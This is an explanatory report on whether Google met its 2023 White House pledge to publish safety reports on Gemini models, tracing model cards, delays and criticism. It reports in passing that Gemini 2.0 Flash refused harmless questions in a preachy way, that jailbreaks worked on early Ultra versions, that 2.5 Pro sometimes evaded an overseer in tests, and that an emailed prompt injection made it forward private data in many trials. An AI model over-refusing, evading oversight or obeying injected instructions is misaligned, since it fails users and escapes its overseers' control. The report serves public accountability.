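# Whether Google kept its White House pledge to publish reports on major model releases

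## What did Google promise, and which models does the promise cover?

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety of artificial intelligence. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a copy of the announcement in an online archive of AI policy, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the sixth commitment, the reporting pledge, they promised to publish a report on each significant new model that covered its capabilities, limitations and risks and how the company had tested it. The pledge covers generative models, which produce text, images or other content on request. Google's main ones are the Gemini models, developed by its laboratory Google DeepMind and released since December 2023.

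The companies faced no penalty for breaking their word, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the signatories on their public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and called the lack of a mechanism for monitoring these public promises a key design flaw. Ee and O'Brien had already questioned how much force such promises would have without legislation in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a 2023 commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Google said in *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together* that it was proud to join and would build trust by sharing regular progress reports on its work.

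### Model cards and technical reports

The pledge calls for "reports" and prescribes no format. Google publishes two kinds of document that could serve.

A model card is a short document on a model's uses, limits, test results and safety measures. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page defines the cards as "simple, structured overviews" of how the developer designed and evaluated a model. Google's *Model Cards* traces the idea to a 2018 Google research paper and explains that the format has to vary with the kind of model. A technical report is much longer, reads like a research paper, and gives the detail that a card only summarizes.

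Model cards and technical reports come out on different schedules. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series reached general availability, when a company declares a model finished and offers it as a regular product. Until then, the only report available to users of the new model is the model card, if there is one.

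### The wording of the pledge

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of the commitments. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave examples of released models that a new one would have to beat: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

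The sixth commitment starts from a purpose: people should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the AI systems they use. To that end the companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Every adjective there narrows the promise. Google owes no report on a model that it keeps in-house, and presumably none on a minor update, though the White House did not define "significant". The reports "should include" four things:

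- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, among them tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon;
- significant limitations in performance that affect what the model is suitable for;
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks, such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, here in order to judge whether it is fit to deploy.

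The commitment's heading also lists the model's capabilities and its appropriate and inappropriate uses. Wang and colleagues split the commitment into seven yes-or-no items for scoring: capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing.

The pledge has one narrow exception. Companies need to report dangerous-capability evaluations only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A laboratory could reasonably withhold test details that would help someone build a weapon. The exception does not cover limitations, bias or adversarial testing, and the pledge does not exempt commercial secrets. The exception's weakness is that each company decides for itself what is responsible to disclose. Unless the company says it has withheld something, an outsider can't tell whether it withheld a result or never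 ran the test.

In the first commitment, on red-teaming, the companies agreed to test major public releases for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks. They also committed to disclosing their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same transparency reports, so a complete report covers how the company tested the model as well as what it found.

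Google's early account of its compliance was looser than the pledge itself. Google wrote in *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* that it was publishing regular reports on capabilities, limitations and uses, and gave a midyear update on its AI Principles as the latest example. That kind of update describes company-wide practices, whereas the pledge calls for a report on each release.

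### What the pledge leaves open

Careful readers disagree about what the commitments require. Two researchers on the study by Wang and colleagues independently scored 16 companies on 30 items and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. The team named the commitments' ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. Three gaps matter most for the reporting pledge.

The pledge sets no deadline for publishing reports, so a company that publishes late has not missed a written one. Some of the surrounding text does suggest prompt publication. In its introduction, the White House described a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and counted publishing the test results as part of that duty. The adversarial testing also helps decide whether a model is fit to deploy, so a company that does it properly has results by launch day. A report that arrives after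 people have used a model for months does little for the stated purpose.

It is also unclear what counts as a "public release". AI companies often let people use a model before they declare it finished, under labels such as "experimental" or "preview". Google's *Experimental models*, a page of developer documentation online in October 2024, described such models as "available for all users" but not meant for use in finished products. Google could replace one without notice and did not guarantee that it would ever become stable. By July 2026, Google distinguished between the two labels. Preview models could be used in finished products, usually with billing switched on and at least two weeks' notice before withdrawal, while experimental models typically should not be.

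If anyone can open and use one of these early versions, it is a public release in the ordinary sense of the term. The White House text is about what users should understand, and someone typing questions into an experimental model is a user. Google Cloud, the company's cloud computing business, defines a *stable* model as "a publicly released model version" that it supports for production use. That might suggest that earlier versions are not quite public releases, but it is a weak argument for excluding them because the definition does not rule out other kinds of public release.

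The phrase "current industry frontier" is the hardest to interpret. It could mean the frontier in July 2023, when the companies signed, which would fix the threshold at the level of GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Or it could mean the frontier when each new model is released, so the threshold would rise over time.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a lighter, faster model that Google released in 2025, after the first version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google wrote in its model card that changes in architecture helped Gemini 2.5 perform significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, so 2.5 Flash probably outperforms GPT-4 and PaLM 2 as they stood in July 2023. Google therefore owed a report on 2.5 Flash if the bar is fixed at that date, but not if the bar rises as better models come out, because the stronger 2.5 Pro was already available. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to be covered on either reading. When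 Google announced an upgraded preview of it that year, the company called it "our most intelligent model yet" and said it led LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes on their answers.

Both readings have drawbacks. A fixed bar covers more and more releases as cheap models overtake the best of 2023, until "frontier" no longer describes them. A moving bar lets a company release very capable models without any report, so long as a rival's model is slightly better at the time. On balance the moving bar fits the words better, since "current" and "currently released" are odd ways to describe a permanent line, and the named models look like illustrations. Nolan and Kahn (2025) also read the pledge this way in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in *Fortune*. They wrote of models beyond the state of the art at the time, and judged 2.5 Pro almost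 certainly in scope. The moving bar is also more favorable to Google, because it covers fewer models.

Both readings require someone to decide what "overall more powerful" means, because the White House named no benchmark. For example, it's unclear whether a model that leads on coding but trails on everything else would count.

### The September 2023 version

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. The White House changed the sentence on scope for the September round. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers a new model if it is more powerful overall than anything the same company has produced so far. The White House probably made this change because most of the new signatories were well behind the leading companies and would rarely have had to publish a report under the July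 wording. The wording of the reporting pledge did not change.

The change would matter for Google whenever a new Gemini model beat Google's previous best model but not its competitors' best. The September measure would cover such a model, but the July measure would not if its bar rises as the industry's best models improve. The September measure would still not cover 2.5 Flash, which trailed Google's own 2.5 Pro. It is unclear from the September text whether the first seven companies also adopted the new measure. Since Google signed in July, it is safer to hold it to the July wording.

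In both versions, the companies say they intend to keep their promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Neither version gives an end date or mentions a change of president. The text also doesn't specify which country's regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues. Laws passed since 2023 may qualify.

### Similar promises in the G7 code and at Seoul

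Google has endorsed two later sets of promises that overlap with the pledge. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Google's *How we’re partnering with the industry, governments and civil society* lists it among the codes the company supports, and Nolan and Kahn say Google committed to follow it.

The third action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is close to the White House text. Under it, developers should publish transparency reports for "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems", whether or not a system beats the frontier. The G7 added human rights and privacy risks to the list of contents, and asked developers to keep the reports up to date and clear enough for users to interpret a system's output. Instead of a specific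 exception for dangerous capabilities, the code has soft wording throughout: organizations "should" act, "as appropriate", in a manner commensurate with the risks. The code also has no deadline.

Unlike the White House pledge, the code gained a follow-up process. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary questionnaire on how developers apply the code. Google (2025) wrote in its answers, published in April 2025, that its model cards and technical reports contain the details and results of its safety evaluations and red-teaming, and that it publishes them "regularly". When asked how its documentation reflects significant new releases, Google pointed to its annual company-wide progress reports. It gave no publication timetable tied to a model's launch.

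The Seoul commitments date from 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in South Korea. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists "Google / Google DeepMind" among 16 signatories. In the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirmed a set of current best practices, including publicly reporting capabilities, limitations and appropriate and inappropriate uses, but did not promise a report for every release.

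The Seoul commitments mostly added other promises. Each company was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024. The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out these measures, including risk assessments, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing their models. The commitments define "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals them is also covered.

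The Seoul text allows wider exceptions than the 2023 reporting pledge. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share the details with trusted parties, including its home government, as appropriate. A company could cite the Seoul text, but not the reporting pledge, to justify keeping an evaluation private for business reasons.

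### Coverage, timing and content

For each Gemini release, then, there are three things to establish.

The first question is whether the pledge covers a model, because it doesn't require a report on a model outside its scope, even if one would be useful. This report mainly uses the July 2023 wording and treats the frontier as moving when more capable models are released. It also considers a fixed threshold where that would change the answer.

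We judge timing by the gap between the day the public could first use a model and the day Google published a report on it. The pledge sets no deadline, so the gap alone can't establish whether Google broke it, but it does show whether people had the information while they were deciding whether to rely on the model. The date of general availability also matters because Google ties its technical reports to it.

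To meet the content requirement, a report must include the four items and the testing procedures promised in the first commitment. A page of benchmark scores is not enough, even if Google publishes it on launch day. The exception may cover missing dangerous-capability results, but not missing results from adversarial testing.

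## What did Google publish for its models from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 2.0?

Google published a technical report on Gemini 1.0 the day it released the first of those models, and another when it announced Gemini 1.5. But it published a model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash four months after the public began using the model, and ten weeks after Google began offering it as a finished product.

| Model | First public use | First report |
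|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 6 December 2023 | 6 December 2023 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 8 February 2024 | 6 December 2023, with an update by 8 February 2024 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Spring 2024, after a limited preview from 15 February | 15 February 2024, with an update in May |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 (experimental) | 15 April 2025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 (experimental) | No card in Google's index |

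### Gemini 1.0

Gemini 1.0 came in three sizes: Ultra, the largest; Pro, in the middle; and Nano, which runs on phones. Google released only the two smaller ones at first. On 6 December 2023, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced that Google's chatbot Bard would run on a version of Pro from that day, and that developers could use Pro from 13 December. Google held Ultra back to finish safety checks on it, including red-teaming by outside groups.

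The split matters because the pledge probably didn't cover Pro, which wasn't clearly "more powerful" than the frontier. In Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Pro scored below OpenAI's GPT-4 on eight of nine text benchmarks and led only on a coding test, by 67.7% to 67.0%. PaLM 2, Google's previous best model, also beat Pro on five of the seven benchmarks that had scores for both.

The case for counting Ultra as in scope is much stronger. Google reported that it beat the best previous results on 30 of 32 benchmarks, including every image and video test. Ultra beat GPT-4 on eight of the nine text benchmarks, but four of those wins were by a point or less. Its headline score of 90.0% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, also depended on a method in which the model works through each question up to 32 times and usually gives the most common answer. With a simpler method, Ultra scored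 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Still, Google wrote that Ultra "outperforms all current models", and it is reasonable to judge the company by that claim.

The December report covered capabilities well but gave few safety results. Google did measure one important limitation, factual errors. The last stage of training cut the share of inaccurate answers from Pro on a test set from 7.9% to 3.4%. On societal risks, Google listed the areas its impact assessments covered, such as child safety and representation, but gave no findings on bias. It described "ongoing testing" for dangerous capabilities in biology, persuasion and cybersecurity, also without results. On red-teaming, Google wrote that outside groups were testing the models in areas listed in the White House commitments, with a footnote linking to the pledge, but it did not report their findings. It promised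 to add more detail before Ultra became generally available.

Google released Ultra to the public on 8 February 2024 through Gemini Advanced, a paid version of its chatbot. The announcement, *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024), linked to an updated technical report. The expanded text of *Gemini* is consistent with that date, since it describes Gemini Advanced as available and Ultra's release to developers as still to come. It also includes a model card for Ultra, although in December Google had described its model cards as internal documents.

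The update filled most of the gaps. Google now gave findings on five kinds of dangerous capability:

- **Cyberattacks:** Ultra solved various entry-level hacking challenges, but every model struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning. The models were also poor at spotting security flaws in source code.
- **Persuasion and deception:** The models sometimes deceived or influenced people in one-on-one conversations, with mixed results overall.
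- **Self-proliferation:** Google tested whether agents running on the models could acquire resources and improve themselves. They were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks.
- **Situational awareness:** Without hints, the models generally failed to notice chances to modify the computer systems around them.
- **Weapons:** Experts assessed answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google separately set more than 360 closed-ended questions on hazardous chemicals. It concluded that the models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

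These are summaries, without pass rates or any threshold at which Google would have delayed the release. Google said that a separate paper would give more detail. The pledge's exception for dangerous-capability results could partly explain why Google was vague about weapons, but it is harder to see why publishing the success rates on persuasion would be dangerous.

Google also reported that its red-teamers found that simple jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, worked on early versions. Those versions also complied with requests that promoted violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google wrote that it used these findings to fix later versions. In a second, more structured exercise, testers found weaknesses in Ultra across Google's content policies even when they did not push hard, and more when they did. Google gave no success rates for either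 exercise. Outside groups tested a December 2023 version of Ultra over several weeks and wrote their own reports, but Google described their methods and not their conclusions.

The bias results were more specific. Ultra's average score on a standard test of stereotyping was close to zero, meaning it neither reinforced nor countered stereotypes. Google cautioned that capable models now get almost every question right on most tests of this kind, so a good score means little. It also found that its models did worse on images from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe, and that they would make unfounded guesses about people in pictures when prompted. The limitations Google listed were that language models still make things up and struggle with causal and logical reasoning, which was true of almost any model of the time.

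By Ultra's launch day, Google had published a report that addressed all four required topics, though with little detail on red-teaming results. The weaker December report accompanied a model that the pledge probably did not cover.

### Gemini 1.5

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024, a week after Ultra's release, and published a technical report the same day. At first only selected developers and business customers could use the model. Google opened it more widely that spring, when the report was already public.

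However, the report did not at first include results from dangerous-capability evaluations, which the pledge required. Google added them in an expanded version in May 2024, so people who started using 1.5 Pro in April could read about what it did well but not about whether it could help with a cyberattack. This delay was short compared with later ones.

It's debatable whether the pledge required Google to publish a report on 1.5 Pro. The company presented the model as roughly equal to Ultra on most tasks and cheaper to run. Its main advance was that it could take in up to a million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes) at once. If the pledge applies to any model more powerful than the best ones of July 2023, it covered 1.5 Pro for the same reason it covered Ultra. But if a new model has to be more powerful than the best one available at its release, 1.5 Pro was out of scope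 because it mostly matched the best existing model.

### Gemini 2.0

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December 2024. It made the model generally available on 5 February 2025, according to Google Cloud's product documentation page *Gemini 2.0 Flash*. Google's online index lists the model card as "updated" on 15 April 2025, which leaves open the possibility of an earlier version, but Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives that same day as its publication date.

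The card therefore came 125 days after the experimental release and 69 days after general availability. The second delay is more damaging because Google can't argue that a model it had declared finished was not yet a "public release". It could argue this about the experimental model, although anyone could use it.

Google wrote in the card that it had carried out "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" before release, and that an internal safety council had reviewed results before making release decisions. So Google had at least some of the promised information in December or February but did not publish it until April.

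The card Google published also contained much less than the Ultra report. It covers capabilities in detail, with scores on 13 benchmarks. Its account of limitations is partly generic and repeats the Ultra report's warnings about made-up facts and weak causal reasoning. It also names two problems specific to the model's safety training: Flash refused some harmless questions, such as "Do I sound Italian?", and its refusals could sound preachy.

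Google reported its safety evaluation results only as changes from an older model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of its content policies fell by one percentage point for text and rose by 1.5 points when the model answered questions about images. Google did not give the starting rates, so a reader can't tell whether the fall for text halved the violations, as it would from a rate of 2%, or hardly mattered, as it would from 40%. Google did say that the violation rates for images "remained low" overall.

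The card lacks the rest of the required content. Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results and did not say that it was withholding any. It described human and automated red-teaming but noted that the scores in the card did not come from red-teaming. The card does not discuss fairness or bias. Of the four items the pledge calls for, the card covers only limitations and part of the safety evaluations.

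A technical report could have made up for this, but Google was holding its next one until the 2.5 series became generally available, so users of 2.0 Flash would have to wait until then for a report.

Whether all this broke the pledge depends on which models the pledge covered. The card compares Flash only with other Gemini models, so it doesn't show how Flash ranked in the industry. If the pledge covered any model stronger than those available when it was made, it clearly covered Flash, which scored 90.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems on which Google had measured GPT-4 at 52.9% in 2023. The prompting may have differed, but not enough to explain that gap. The likelier reading is that the pledge covered only models stronger than any others available when they were released. In that case, it probably didn't cover Flash, because competitors already had stronger models, such as OpenAI's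 o1.

The September 2023 wording, which compares a model with the same company's previous best, would probably have covered Flash. Flash beat 1.5 Pro on 10 of the 13 benchmarks in the card, though it was clearly worse at finding information in very long texts. But Google signed the July version, so the September wording does not settle whether Google's pledge covered Flash.

Google never published a separate card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a larger model it released in February 2025. In a footnote to its index, Google says it released the model "as an experimental model only". The pledge has no exception for experimental models, so the label alone doesn't excuse the missing card. But 2.0 Pro was probably behind the industry frontier, given the competition at the time.

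### How outside researchers scored Google

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check of the companies' promises for this period. They scored each company on 30 items, giving a point for each item if they found public documents from the company showing that it had done what the item described. They ignored news reports and leaks, and counted only information they had gathered by 31 December 2024.

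Google scored 76.7%, or 23 of the 30 points. That put it third, behind OpenAI at 83.3% and Anthropic at 80%, and above the average of 53%. On the reporting pledge, it got six of the seven points, missing only the one for adversarial testing results.

Some of those points were easy to get. All 16 companies passed on capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to advertise, and all but Apple passed on inappropriate uses. Only five companies, including Google, passed on safety evaluations. The five that passed on adversarial testing were Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The researchers denied Amazon that point because it had described its red-teaming methods but not the results. Google's card for 2.0 Flash had the same weakness.

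For items about a particular model, Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship at the end of 2024. By then Google had replaced Ultra with newer models, so the some red-teaming findings it had published for Ultra did not raise its score above zero. The 1.5 models were its latest finished family, and 2.0 Flash was still experimental. Google also lost a point under the separate commitment on red-teaming, where the researchers credited it for testing both internally and with outsiders but not for covering every risk the White House had listed.

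A score of six out of seven is good evidence that Google was disclosing most of the right kinds of information by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence that it kept its pledge to publish a report on each significant release. The researchers accepted blog posts, press releases and general product policies as evidence. Adobe, for example, got its point on inappropriate uses for its user guidelines. A company could therefore score well without publishing a single report that contained everything it had promised to disclose about a model.

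The study also doesn't measure how promptly documents were published. A document published months after a model's release earned the same point as one published on launch day, if it appeared before the cutoff. The cutoff came less than three weeks after the experimental release of 2.0 Flash, so the score doesn't reflect how long that model's card took to appear or how little it contained.

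## What happened when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a report?

Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, a day after its late card for Gemini 2.0 Flash. By then the public had been using 2.5 Pro for 22 days. Flash users had waited far longer for a card, but the 2.5 Pro delay drew much more criticism because Google had presented that model as the best in the industry.

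### From launch to technical report

Google announced an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March in *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), a blog post by Google DeepMind's chief technology officer. Kavukcuoglu wrote that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" and had debuted at the top of the LMArena leaderboard. It was available that day to Gemini Advanced subscribers and to developers through Google AI Studio, a site for trying out models. The post gives benchmark scores in some detail but does not mention safety.

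Four days later, Google opened the model to all Gemini app users for free. Google said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap" (Android Authority, 2025). Google's monthly roundup, *The latest AI news we announced in March*, confirms the release to all Gemini users, and TIME put the number of free users at hundreds of millions.

On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". The report had not appeared when they published their article a week later.

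The card of 16 April was short, at six pages according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) or eight according to TIME. In it, Google promised separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations, "including one coming soon".

On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included dangerous-capability results and mentioned outside testers. It updated the card again on 9 May to cover a new preview of the model. Google's own pages confirm the other publication dates, but the 28 April date comes from TIME and from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI.

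Google made 2.5 Pro generally available on 17 June, 84 days after the experimental release. The announcement, *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025), linked to the technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which has the same date. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) later said that the longer report seemed to arrive in late June, months after the full version, but Google's dates put the report and the full version on the same day.

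### What the documents contained

Google covered all four of the topics in the pledge only in the June report.

| Required content | First card, 16 April | 17-page card, as of 9 May | Technical report, 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Brief section, no dangerous-capability results | Changes from an older model, plus results in four dangerous areas | The same kinds of results, with updates for later versions |
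| Limitations | Brief | Mostly generic, plus needless refusals and a preachy tone | Also some specific weaknesses, such as repetition in very long tasks |
| Societal risks | Probably nothing on bias | Nothing on bias | Findings on bias in answers about images |
| Adversarial testing | No results | Methods only | Success rates for automated attacks, and summaries from outside testers |

The entry on bias in the first card is an inference. Even the longer, 17-page version does not discuss bias, so the first card probably didn't either. Dataconomy (2025) reported that experts complained that the first card did not discuss the Frontier Safety Framework. One of them, Peter Wildeford, argued that publishing so little, weeks after launch, made it impossible to verify Google's safety commitments. Another, Thomas Woodside, pointed out that Google's last published dangerous-capability results were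 for a model it had announced in February 2024.

The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. In the 17-page card, Google reported that the March version of 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical level but had passed the alert threshold for one, the level at which a model could make high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within a few months, and wrote that it was speeding up its safeguards.

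The public had therefore been using the model for more than a month before Google disclosed this warning. Google sets the thresholds well below the dangerous level, so the warning doesn't show that the release was reckless. But the pledge asks companies to publish this kind of result. The exception for irresponsible disclosures can't explain the delay, since Google did eventually publish the warning.

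The other results were more reassuring. Experts found the March version's answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics detailed and sometimes potentially usable, but the model did not consistently get past the hardest steps. It solved two of five challenges that required it to avoid an overseer's notice, and two of 11 that tested whether it could understand its own situation and change it to reach a goal.

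In the June report, Google updated some of these figures for later versions of the model. On one benchmark, the model solved six of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from four, and Google compared those challenges to the work of an experienced professional. On a set of AI research tasks, the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions. Google still concluded that the model had triggered one cyber alert and reached no critical level.

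The June report was also the first to give red-teaming results. Google had other Gemini models attack 2.5 Pro and found violations of its policy on dangerous content 24.3% of the time, down from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In the test, the attacker sent an email with instructions to forward the user's private information. Depending on how Google generated the instructions, the attack worked in 31% to 64% of 500 test scenarios, a risk that people considering connecting the model to an inbox in March could not have learned about from Google's reports.

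On bias, Google found that its newer models made fewer unfounded guesses about people in pictures than Gemini 1.5 had, but were more likely to make them about people with lighter skin. Outside testers also examined whether malicious users could use 2.5 Pro to radicalize people or harm democracy. Google shared their findings with its own teams but did not publish them.

Google did not name its outside testers in any of these documents. PauseAI found no mention of external testing in the first card, and the 17-page version refers only to "third party external testers". In the June report, Google wrote that the testers were civil society and commercial organizations, that it had paid them, and that they had worked with the 6 May preview for several weeks. They did not test the final version, which *Gemini 2.5*, a post for developers, says was the same as a preview from 5 June (Basu Mallick and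 Kilpatrick, 2025). The outside testing that Google described in detail therefore began at least six weeks after the public got the model.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared seven companies' disclosures in July 2025. The comparison understates what Google had published by then because it used the 17-page card and not the June report. The institute counted eight pages on severe risks in Google's card, compared with 36 in Anthropic's document for Claude 4, 16 in OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini, and one in Meta's for Llama 4. It found no relevant model card for xAI's Grok 3. External evaluations took up half a page in Google's card, two pages in Anthropic's and five in OpenAI's.

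Page counts are a crude measure, but the Future of Life Institute also rated the level of detail. It found Google's reporting highly detailed on cyberattacks, AI research and deception, and moderately detailed on biological and chemical weapons. It also noted that Google had tested whether the model *could* deceive an overseer, but not whether it tended to. By May, Google's reporting on dangerous capabilities was therefore respectable by industry standards, though the comparison did not measure how long each company took to publish.

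### The critics and Google's replies

Within days of the launch, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, accused Google of breaking its promises to the US government and called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory." It argued that the pledge clearly covered the model, because Google itself had described it as state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks. Without a report, nobody outside Google could know whether the company had done any safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help someone build a biological weapon, and 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than theirs.

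Google had not replied to Transformer by the time Transformer published. Google gave a partial answer in its 2 April statement to Nolan and Kahn, saying it had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release. Staff outside the team that built the model run the assurance evaluations, which cover matters such as harmful content and bias. Google describes its dangerous-capability tests separately, and the quoted statement did not mention them.

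In the 17-page card, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. This suggests that Google may have relied on the older model's results to launch 2.5 Pro and finished testing the new model afterwards. Google did not date the tests, so this remains unconfirmed.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or plane to market and check its safety later. The comparison is a little unfair if Google tested the model before launch, as it said it did. But Wachter also argued that responsible research means being open about what a system can do, and Google didn't address that in its statement.

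Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, criticized Google before the card appeared. He stressed that the companies had made these promises voluntarily, and said that if they couldn't keep even those, they were releasing models too quickly. After the card came out, he called it "meager" and saw a "race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency", Kahn and Nolan reported.

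Bankston suggested that the results were missing either because Google had not finished its safety testing or because it had a new policy of withholding results until a model's full release. Google published the 17-page card seven weeks before the full release, which is evidence against such a policy. Unfinished testing fits the evidence better, though Google may have been slow to write up its results.

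A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had reneged on its commitments, and that it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Bankston worried that this schedule would leave out specialized versions of a model, which can behave quite differently from the original. Google did add the May preview to its model card, with new scores from its automated safety tests. But the only dangerous-capability tests it reran were some of those on hacking, and it relied on the March version's results for the rest.

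### The "experimental release" defense

Google gave its main explanation on 3 April, when Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because it was an experimental release. According to TIME's account of that interview, Doshi said Google had already run safety tests. The company aimed to release such models in a limited way, gather feedback and improve them, then publish a card when it launched them for production use.

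The pledge has no exception for experimental releases, but Google could argue that a limited trial isn't public. That argument might have been plausible on 25 March, when the Gemini app offered the model only to paying subscribers. It was no longer plausible when Doshi gave the interview, five days after Google opened the model to every user of the app.

The feedback argument also fits poorly with what Google did next. The first card described the model people had been using since March, so Google had not been waiting for a better model to document. That card called the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but Google explained in a footnote to the May update that it was renaming that model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The launch post and the May card also list the same benchmark scores for the March version: 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, and 63.8%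 on a test of fixing real software.

In announcing general availability, Doshi named companies, including Snap, that had already been using the latest versions of 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash in production for weeks, so general availability did not mark the start of production use either.

Parts of the defense are sound. The pledge sets no deadline, and it is reasonable to hold back a long technical report until a model stops changing. Kahn and Nolan also noted that Google still placed some limits on how people could use the preview. TIME reported that OpenAI took 22 days, as long as Google did, to publish a safety report on Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025.

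None of this explains why Google couldn't publish a short, provisional card at launch. Google said it already had test results, and it could have revised an early card, just as it later revised the published one twice in just over three weeks.

The delay also lasted for most of the time that 2.5 Pro led its rivals, which matters if the pledge covers models that lead the industry when they are released. OpenAI released o3, along with a safety report, on 16 April, the day Google's first model card for 2.5 Pro came out. In the comparison Google published in May, o3 beat the March version of 2.5 Pro on several benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and the software test, though not on science questions.

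### The British lawmakers' letter

The campaign continued after the technical report came out. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI announced a protest for 30 June 2025 and said it expected more than 100 people to attend. Its British branch organized an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and published it on 29 August.

TIME reported 60 signatories from several parties, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

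The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They rejected the experimental label, arguing that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, and asked Google to do three things:

- define "deployment" so that it includes any publicly accessible model;
- publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models;
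- state, for each release, which government agencies and independent groups tested the model, and when.

The letter relied entirely on the Seoul commitments and did not mention the 2023 White House pledge. This affects what the complaint can establish, because only the Seoul commitments call for companies to explain what part outsiders play in testing. Google's silence about who had tested 2.5 Pro was therefore a problem under those commitments but much less of one under the pledge.

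PauseAI made a similar distinction, accusing Google of violating only the spirit of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, but of explicitly violating the promise to explain outsiders' role. Its claim that none of Google's reports stated whether governments were involved in testing was slightly too strong. In the June report, Google wrote that it brings in outside groups, including "a government body", for models with new capabilities or much better performance. Google did not identify the body or say whether that body had tested 2.5 Pro.

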